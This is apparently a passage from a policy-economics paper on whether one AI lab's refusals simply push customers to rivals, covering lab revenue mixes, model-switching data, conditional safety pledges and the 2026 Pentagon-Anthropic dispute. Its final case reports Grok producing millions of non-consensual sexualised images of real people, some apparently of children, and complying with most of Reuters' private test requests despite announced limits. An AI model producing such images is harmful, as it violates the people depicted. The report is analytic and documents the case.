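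Customers who strongly prefer one supplier may try to evade its refusal instead of leaving. On restricted sites, people spent almost three times as many minutes getting around the blocks as the number of minutes they moved to other sites. Segmentation could have the same effect in AI. A refused customer that finds one lab's model much better suited to the job may use a false name or a reseller before settling for another model. The displacement share would then be low, but much of the harm would continue at the lab that had refused.

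Market structure partly determines how good a refused customer's alternatives are. Two communities that Reddit banned could copy its software but not its audience, and both lost members. A refused mortgage borrower could get nearly the same loan elsewhere. Segmentation reduces displacement when it leaves refused customers with only poor substitutes, and increases it when some suppliers become used to serving the customers that others drop, as in auditing.

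A rule that covers every supplier can limit the harm from refused customers who switch suppliers, but only if regulators can enforce it. All auditors of listed companies answer to the same regulator, and the government-backed agencies apply their conditions to mortgages from both banks and non-banks. The guidance on leveraged loans, however, did not cover non-banks. The age-verification laws applied to XVideos, but the states did little to enforce them against it for the first two years. Florida and others have since sued its owner.

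Brown and colleagues discuss another way to enforce these laws, in which a phone or computer verifies its owner's age once and sends the result to every pornography site, even through a VPN. This could stop people from getting around a block, but not from moving to a site that ignores the signal. If the 1.41 minutes that continued through VPNs then split evenly between moving and stopping, as the other 0.98 minutes did, time on the 25 largest sites would fall by 26 percent instead of 10. The true fall would probably be smaller, because people who bother to use a VPN are likely to be more determined than those who left.

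## The AI market: how far labs specialise and whether they still race

Anthropic earns about four fifths of its revenue from businesses, while OpenAI earns half from businesses and half from consumers. The two labs therefore specialise to some degree, but OpenAI's customer mix moved quickly toward Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026.

### Who pays each lab

Anthropic filed a registration statement on 26 October 2026 and updated it in November, as American companies must publish one before they sell shares to the public. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile that draws on the filing, 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from metered use of its models and 21 percent from subscriptions. These figures do not separate businesses from consumers, because a hobbyist can pay for metered use and a company can buy subscriptions for its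 staff.

Customer size is a better guide to how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from organisations. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000, and together provided 74 percent of its revenue. They paid an average of about $2.2 million each, while the other 40 million or so customers paid an average of about $230. Customers that large are almost certainly organisations, so organisations must provide at least about three quarters of the total. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* puts the figure at 80 percent. It also forecasts that 5.4 percent of American internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30 percent for ChatGPT and 21.8 percent for Google's Gemini.

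OpenAI is still a private company, but its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described the third quarter in an interview. Friar said that business revenue had doubled since the second quarter, that consumer revenue had grown by 20 percent, and that each now made up half the total, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. Since the total was $10 billion, these growth rates imply the following figures for the second quarter:

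| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's business revenue | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| OpenAI's consumer revenue | $4.2 billion | $5 billion |
| Business share of OpenAI's revenue | 37% | 50% |
| Overlap with Anthropic | 57% | 70% |

The last row adds up the smaller of the two labs' revenue shares in each segment. Labs with the same mix of customers would score 100 percent, and labs with no segment in common would score zero. The calculation assumes that Anthropic earned 80 percent of its revenue from businesses in both quarters. The measure is crude because two labs could both sell to businesses but serve different industries.

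Comparing the labs' total revenue is harder because Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft differently. When a customer spends $1 on a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole dollar and OpenAI counts only its own cut of about 20 cents (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter. Nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud providers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If Anthropic counted only 20 cents of each of those dollars, its revenue for the quarter would be about $10.2 billion, almost the same as OpenAI's. The cut varies between partnerships, so the true figure could be well above that. OpenAI's method probably also understates the share of its revenue that comes from businesses, because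 customers who buy through a cloud provider are mostly companies.

Figures for the other labs are less complete. Google sells to every segment, but much of its business AI comes bundled with its office software and cloud services (Pejic, 2026, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*). Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. SpaceX earns money from subscribers and advertisers through its subsidiary xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and runs the social network X. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

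The Chinese labs that release downloadable models differ in how they make money. Zhipu (Z.ai) earned about 85 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own machines. MiniMax earned about 70 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from consumer apps. Moonshot and DeepSeek compete mainly for software developers, but part of the revenue from their models goes to other companies that host them.

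The leading labs differ more clearly in whether they sell advertising than in whether they serve businesses or consumers. ChatGPT's advertising business reached a yearly rate of $1 billion within 200 days of its launch, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. Anthropic has never sold an advertisement, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign in the filing that it plans to.

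### Whether customers stay with one lab

Segmentation can soften a race only if customers are slow to leave when a rival releases a better model. The best public data on this come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and can switch to another lab's model by changing one line of code.

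In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) examined three model releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, developers used its predecessor less, but their use of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta did not obviously fall. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, developers adopted it quickly and no comparable model lost users, so Flash seems to have attracted new demand.

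Claude 3.7 Sonnet also stayed popular even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much per input token and scored 73 percent on a coding test, compared with Claude's 60. Fradkin concludes that models differ horizontally (in which users they suit) as well as vertically (in overall quality). Some developers preferred Claude for reasons the test did not measure, or had built their software around it.

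Fradkin also found that many apps use models from several labs at once. Two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, relied most on Claude but also made heavy use of Gemini and DeepSeek. This makes displacement easier, because if Anthropic refused a task from such an app, the app could send it within seconds to another lab where it is already a customer.

These results come from three releases over three months, and other events could have affected usage at the same time. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was at first free with a limit on each developer's usage.

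#### How quickly a model loses its share

A longer study, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), found less favourable results for the labs. It followed sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 and measured each model version's share of total revenue, starting four weeks after the version appeared. A typical frontier version (one among the most capable tenth of those available at its release) lost half its share within 12 weeks and 96 percent within a year.

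Newer versions from other labs took about four fifths of the lost share, or about two thirds under a narrower definition of the frontier. Price competition explained almost none of the loss. The losses also occurred within each app, so they did not come from old apps closing and new ones opening.

Zhang and colleagues find that a simple formula predicts the rate of decline:

rate of decline = buyers' sensitivity to capability × growth in rivals' capability

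If rivals improved half as fast, a model would therefore keep its share for twice as long. How fast a model loses share also depends on what customers use it for. The table shows how much share a lab would lose if it kept selling the same version for six more weeks while rivals improved at their usual pace.

| Use | Weekly rate of decline | Time to lose half the share | Loss over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
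| All uses | 7.0% | 10 weeks | 34% |
| Programming | 8.1% | 9 weeks | 38% |
| Role-play | 2.4% | 7 months | 13% |
| Translation | None | Never | None |

The first row gives 10 weeks instead of 12 because it is calculated from an average rate of decline rather than the typical version's path. Customers leave fastest in programming, which is also where Anthropic and OpenAI compete most directly. A lab that specialised in translation would have much less to fear from a late release.

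Fradkin saw little movement between labs, which seems to conflict with these results. The difference arises partly because Fradkin measured how much developers used each model, while Zhang and colleagues measured shares of a fast-growing market. If a model handled a steady 10 billion tokens a day while the marketplace grew from 50 billion to 250 billion, roughly its growth during Fradkin's three months, the model would lose no business but its share would fall from 20 to 4 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less on the marketplace than before, because total revenue there had grown about twelvefold.

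The study probably overstates how easily most customers leave. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be able to switch, and it does not cover large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use ChatGPT directly. Zhang and colleagues expect slower switching among businesses that have tested a model and built it into their systems. Labs usually move users of their own chatbots to the newest version automatically, so an old version may lose users even faster, but those users stay with the lab.

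A lab's position also lasts longer than any one of its models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a lab carries forward into its next models loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value each year. A lab therefore has some franchise value to protect, but it would lose much of that value within two years if it stopped improving its models.

### Rivals in each other's segments

Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and tests software with little supervision, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex, in April. By late 2026 both companies were combining their coding tools with products for general office work, and Google had its own coding tool, Antigravity.

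OpenAI has since done more to pursue Anthropic's customers. It dropped some projects, including a video app, and gave Codex more resources. Friar said that Anthropic's success had shown the value of selling through several cloud providers, which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had made difficult. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the lab's recovery to new models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on tools that automate work.

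In the two-lab model, strong tastes protect prices, and the resulting profits give each lab something to lose. But Anthropic estimates that its price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue. Its adjusted profit margin, which leaves out staff shares and some charitable gifts, fell from 19 to 15 percent, though Anthropic blamed mainly the cost of renting computing capacity at short notice. OpenAI's adjusted margin was −109 percent (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Neither lab's specialisation has yet brought the large, safe profits that would make it cautious.

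Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, from 144 to 47 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the quality of OpenAI's newest model. If that is right, business customers respond to a rival's better model much as the developers on OpenRouter do.

Labs also enter their customers' markets. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product. A lab that expands from general models into law or medicine can therefore drive its customers to a rival.

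Some differences between the labs have lasted. Anthropic has not followed its rivals into image generators or shopping tools, and it ran a 2026 Super Bowl advertisement promising to keep Claude free of advertising. Consumers can choose between chatbots based on such differences, as some did after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. But the labs' products are converging in coding and office work, where customers spend the most. Pejic cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on direct access to models, nearly twice its main rival's share.

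### Do labs with different customers have different safety standards?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, asks outside experts to grade labs for its *AI Safety Index*. The experts consider factors such as how a lab assesses risks, what it discloses and how it plans to control more capable systems. The table gives the December 2025 grades and each lab's main customers.

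| Lab | Main customers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Businesses | C+ |
| OpenAI | Consumers and businesses | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | All segments | C |
| xAI | Consumers and advertisers | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Organisations that run models themselves | D |
| Meta | Advertisers | D |
| DeepSeek | Developers | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Businesses | D− |

The labs' grades do not correspond to the kinds of customers they serve. Anthropic received the highest grade and Alibaba Cloud the lowest, though both sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same grade when their customers overlapped less than they do now.

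Even a clear pattern among eight labs would be hard to interpret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three best grades, but they also have the most capable models, and none of them is Chinese. Any of these facts, or several together, could explain the grades. The index relies heavily on what labs publish, so a careful lab that discloses little may get a worse grade than it deserves.

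It is also uncertain whether a lab's market segment affects its concern for safety or results from it. Anthropic, founded by researchers who left OpenAI, wrote its concern with safety into its legal structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of its board. Founders with such concerns might have chosen business customers because they did not want to sell advertising or compete for attention.

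Employees can also press a lab to be careful, whoever its customers are. Anthropic warned investors that many of its staff joined because of its safety mission, and that some might leave if they thought the company was not living up to it.

A better test would follow one lab as its customers changed. OpenAI's rapid shift toward businesses is such a case, but the company also paused some training in August and September 2026 because of safety and security problems, so any improvement in its standards may not be due to its new customers.

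Anthropic sells mostly to businesses but still has customers who want fewer limits. It estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Some of these customers may have broken only commercial terms, so the figure does not measure dangerous use. It does show that enforcing the rules could cost even a lab that sells mostly to companies a noticeable part of its income.

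### Promises that depend on rivals

Three leading labs with different customers have made their safety promises depend on what rivals do. A lab that felt protected in its own segment would have little need for such a condition.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

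The clause follows the displacement argument, but a second release would still add to the harm if the rival's system were less capable or harder to use. OpenAI itself would judge whether the clause's conditions had been met.

OpenAI may change or drop the clause. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules. By November it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It had also begun to require one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

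In February 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also said that the company might adopt the measures it described only if other developers adopted similar ones. Google serves nearly every segment, so it cannot have been relying on a protected group of customers.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unconditional promise about risk is the most informative of the three, because Anthropic was the most specialised. It had plenty of customers at the time, and its revenue in the first three months of 2026 was $4.7 billion, more than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic said it feared that less careful developers would set the pace. That fear was about the capability race, and loyal business customers could not remove it.

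Mowshowitz finds the same concern in the registration statement. In this reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic would not slow its research unless the whole industry did.

Conditional promises can also support restraint. In the experimental race with Safe and Unsafe moves, when the risk was high, the most successful strategy was to start Safe and then copy the rival. A lab could similarly promise to slow down if the others did, as the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in January 2026. OpenAI's clause lets the company relax its requirements when a rival is careless, but does not commit it to tighten them when a rival is careful.

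### The pacing proposals of November 2026

A month after Mowshowitz's analysis, Anthropic did slow down alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make models more capable.

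If the delay holds back Anthropic's next release by six weeks and rivals continue as usual, figures from OpenRouter suggest that Anthropic's current model would lose about a third of its share on that platform during those weeks. Anthropic would probably lose far less among large companies with contracts, which is where this case best fits the prediction that segmentation softens races.

The benefit may be small. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated that the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. But the estimate covers only timing, and six weeks of security work could make Anthropic's next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

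Money may explain the delay better than specialisation does, since Anthropic announced it just after its overlap with OpenAI had grown. Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days before the announcement and, according to Pejic, raised $107 billion from that sale and a private one. A lab with that much cash can afford to lose some sales for a few weeks. Its share price passed $110 the day after the announcement, up from about $82 a week earlier. Pejic attributes the rise to other news, so investors may not have welcomed the delay, but it did not visibly hurt the share price.

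On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

A shared limit would cost each lab less than stopping alone. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a model loses market share faster when rivals improve faster, so if every lab slowed down, each lab's current model would earn money for longer. A lab could still gain by breaking the agreement, however, so the others would need a way to detect violations.

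OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. If labs published these figures, they could see how far a rival had come before it released a model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival's progress sooner makes restraint easier to sustain.

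Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily manipulate it. A limit on perplexity would also encourage labs to improve their models in other ways, especially through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The race might then continue in a form the limit did not cover.

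Both proposals concern what labs build, and neither depends on who their customers are. If labs reach an agreement, competing more for the same customers could help them enforce it. Bernheim and Whinston showed that firms that meet in several markets can sometimes punish each other more effectively for breaking an agreement. But rivals that are cutting prices to win each other's customers may also trust each other less, which that theory leaves out.

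Meta holds that competition and legal liability are enough to make labs careful. Competition does give labs a reason to provide safety that buyers notice, and this incentive should grow stronger as the leading labs converge. Liability would have to deal with harm to third parties, and it works best when victims can trace the harm to a lab that can pay. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that the costs of a catastrophe could exceed its insurance. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and the responsible lab was worth $1.5 trillion, victims could recover at most 30 percent, and the lab would have no financial reason to prevent the rest.

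## AI cases: what happened when one lab refused a use

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for two purposes. Rival labs soon supplied the department instead, but it is much less clear whether they did so for those two purposes. This is the closest public test of the displacement prediction.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

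American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic was the first leading lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, as Amodei noted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

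Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026, this policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement.

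Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on surveillance and weapons. It argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, the Pentagon can already collect Americans' social media posts and gun permits, and AI could make it practical to search all of them. Anthropic said Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, so a more reliable model might remove that objection.

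In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the military's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand, and all three had already agreed to remove their safeguards for unclassified military work. Claude was then the only model available on the military's classified systems. One official said competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

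Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

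### The suppliers that replaced Anthropic

A few hours later, Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the classified network. xAI had also agreed to supply Grok for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). In May, the Pentagon announced classified agreements with seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Air Force Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* reported that the agreements were for "lawful operational use".

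OpenAI denied that it was the laxer supplier. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as scoring citizens. OpenAI argued that the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's, because it did not rely on usage policies alone.

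Many people were not convinced, and on 2 March OpenAI added terms on surveillance. The new wording covered personal data that the government buys from companies, and the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had not yet signed the changes. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's shifting explanations only raised more questions about what it would do for the government.

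| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's account of its terms after 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons |
| Intelligence agencies | Could use Claude | Need a new agreement |
| How the lab enforces its limits | By contract only | By contract, its own safety systems, cloud-only access and staff with security clearances |

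The row on weapons does not show a disagreement over how strong OpenAI's safeguards are. Altman's first announcement promised "human responsibility for the use of force", which Bloomberg noted was close to existing Pentagon policy and weaker than Anthropic's prohibition. A person can be responsible for a weapon without approving each attack. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because neither the contract's full text nor the military's use of the models is public.

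### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had applied the supply chain label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results within a month.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military purchasing | A 2018 law on government supply chains |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
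| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The label was unlawful | The label stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin also struck down Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The company could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon installed it. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally applied the label, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still sending Anthropic draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

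The Pentagon's case was stronger in Washington, where the law did not require malice. Michael had written that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and this questioning made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding. But the majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges took seriously the danger that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

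There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepted that courts should review national security claims, but argued that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument applies to any limit a supplier sets beyond the law, including OpenAI's if it actually binds the Pentagon.

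The appeals court split two to one. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to accept the request, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

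### Did the refused uses move?

The Pentagon's business moved, but most of the work that needed a new supplier was probably much more ordinary than the surveillance or autonomous weapons Anthropic refused to support. The move does not mean that those uses went ahead with another lab. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, to summarise information, and that it had no connection to weapons. OpenAI would not say whether its models were replacing Claude in that work.

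The Pentagon may not have planned either of the uses the lab refused. OpenAI says the Pentagon shares its commitment to preventing domestic surveillance. If the Pentagon had no such plans, it was objecting to a private company setting limits on it, and the displacement share has no meaning because there were no planned uses to count. If it did have plans, they would be classified.

The closest public example is a contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg reported that one team would use OpenAI's models to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and that xAI was competing separately. But the organisers had selected the team using OpenAI's models before Anthropic lost its contract, and a person would still give the commands. OpenAI says the work complies with its policies.

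Even if both uses moved to OpenAI, the refusal may have reduced harm. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its limits. If OpenAI's safeguards work as described, a prohibited use is more likely to be discovered there than with Claude. The harm per use in the break-even rule would then be lower at OpenAI, and refusal would help even if every use moved. But if OpenAI's critics are right, its terms would permit things that Anthropic's contract prohibited, and the Pentagon could do them openly.

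Refusal also caused some delay. Swapping one model for another takes minutes, Scientific American reported, but Kahn expected the full transition to take much longer, because each replacement needs a security review and staff must learn where the new model makes mistakes. She worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new model's. Switching suppliers can therefore add some danger for a few months, even if the new model is just as good.

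#### When the customer punishes a refusal

In the theoretical models, a lab that refuses a customer loses only that customer's business. Anthropic stood to lose far more than the agreement itself, which was worth up to $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Axios reported at the time. A senior Pentagon official had told Axios that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price". Anthropic says the supply chain label cost it billions of dollars, because companies that wanted military contracts had reason to stop using Claude.

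Segmentation did little to protect Anthropic from this threat. Its business customers had different needs than the Pentagon, but many also sold to the Pentagon, so the government could pressure them. Despite the penalty, Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the start of the year and the third quarter. But every supplier has now seen the penalty, and a smaller lab might not survive one like it.

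The government did not treat Anthropic as easy to replace, either. In April, the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Judge Lin cited news reports that NASA and the NSA had begun to use it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had excluded Anthropic only weeks earlier. A lab can apparently refuse some uses and keep a customer if its model can do something that no rival's can, though this advantage lasts only until the others catch up.

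### Consumers who changed apps

Some ChatGPT users objected to OpenAI's agreement and urged others to cancel. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported estimates from the data company Sensor Tower. On 28 February, the number of Americans who removed the ChatGPT app was 295 percent higher than the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775 percent. American downloads of Claude roughly doubled in two days, rising by 37 percent on 27 February and by another 51 percent the next day. On 2 March, they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

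A 295 percent rise in uninstalls means that about four times as many people removed the app as on the previous day, which can still be a small share of its users. If an app has 1 million users and 500 normally remove it each day, a 295 percent rise brings this to 1,975, so the app loses about an extra 0.15 percent of its users that day.

Growth rates are especially misleading when the two apps differ greatly in size. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. On 2 March, the number of people using Claude around the world rose by 10 percent and the number using ChatGPT by 3 percent. If daily use had the same ratio as the total audiences, these rates imply the following changes, counting Claude's original audience as 1:

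| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Audience before | 60 | 1 |
| Growth that day | 3% | 10% |
| Users gained | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Share of the two apps' audience before | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Share afterwards | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Claude grew more than three times as fast as ChatGPT, but ChatGPT gained 18 times as many users that day. Even a large shift in downloads barely changed the two apps' market shares.

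ChatGPT's American audience fell by 13 percent on Saturday 28 February, but it was only 2 percent smaller than a week earlier. Claude was also becoming more popular before the dispute reached its height, so the boycott cannot explain all of its growth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and stayed in the top ten after them. Its number of free users had grown by more than 60 percent since the start of the year.

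It is less clear whether the shift lasted, because Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March. Later evidence suggests ChatGPT suffered no large, lasting loss. EMARKETER still expected far more Americans to use ChatGPT than Claude in 2026, and OpenAI's consumer revenue was growing in the third quarter. Claude may have kept many of the users it gained in March, but these figures don't distinguish them from people who came later for other reasons.

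The backlash nevertheless seems to have affected OpenAI's decisions. The company added its surveillance terms three days after announcing the agreement, though its employees had also objected, so the change may not have been due to users alone. In this case, serving several segments exposed a lab to pressure from its more cautious customers. Specialisation would remove that check, because a lab that sold only to the military would have no consumers to offend.

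The users were also reacting to the harm they feared rather than to the quality of the product, since ChatGPT worked as well after the agreement as before it. Most of that harm would fall on other people, although some Americans may have worried about being surveilled themselves. Buyers can evidently care about harm to others when the choice between suppliers is simple and widely known, but few uses of AI receive that much attention.

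### Sexualised images made with Grok

In the Pentagon dispute, the more restrictive lab lost a customer. With its chatbot Grok, xAI allowed a use that its main rivals refused, and governments then pressed it to stop.

In late December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualised images. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X over 11 days were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The *New York Times* estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days.

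Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026 and restored access within about three weeks. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing such images, and the European Commission opened its own investigation later that month. But on the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Hegseth announced that the military would add Grok to its networks. xAI therefore kept its government business despite the scandal among consumers.

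xAI first limited image-making on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X said that Grok would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. The *New York Times* found that the first change sharply reduced the number of images, and that Grok's public account largely ignored such requests after the second.

The limits were weaker outside that public account. In mid-January, Reuters reporters asked the Grok chatbot to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, telling it that the people shown had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, and for 29 of 43 later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kinds of request. So users who could no longer make such images in public could often still make them in private without changing supplier.

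How many people moved to other suppliers is unknown, because the published counts covered images on X, not the people who requested them. Alternatives were available. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had found in 2025 that 85 websites offering such images received an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, reported that a forum user claimed to have used Grok and then made more serious material with another company's tool.

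Much of the use probably stopped anyway. Grok produced about 310,000 images on X in the nine days before Elon Musk, who controls xAI, drew attention to the feature, and 4.4 million in the nine days after. Most of those requests were therefore part of a sudden fad, made easy by a free tool on a site people already used. Someone who joined in because others were doing so is less likely to look for a specialised website than someone who had wanted such images for months. However, harm may have fallen less than the number of images, because the most determined users could be the ones who continued.

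The case also differs from a voluntary refusal because several governments acted at once and xAI's main competitors already had stricter rules. Users who left Grok could not simply switch to another leading chatbot for the same use. The pressure on xAI therefore raised the lowest standard among the best-known products, but the specialised websites remained.

### Abusers who change models

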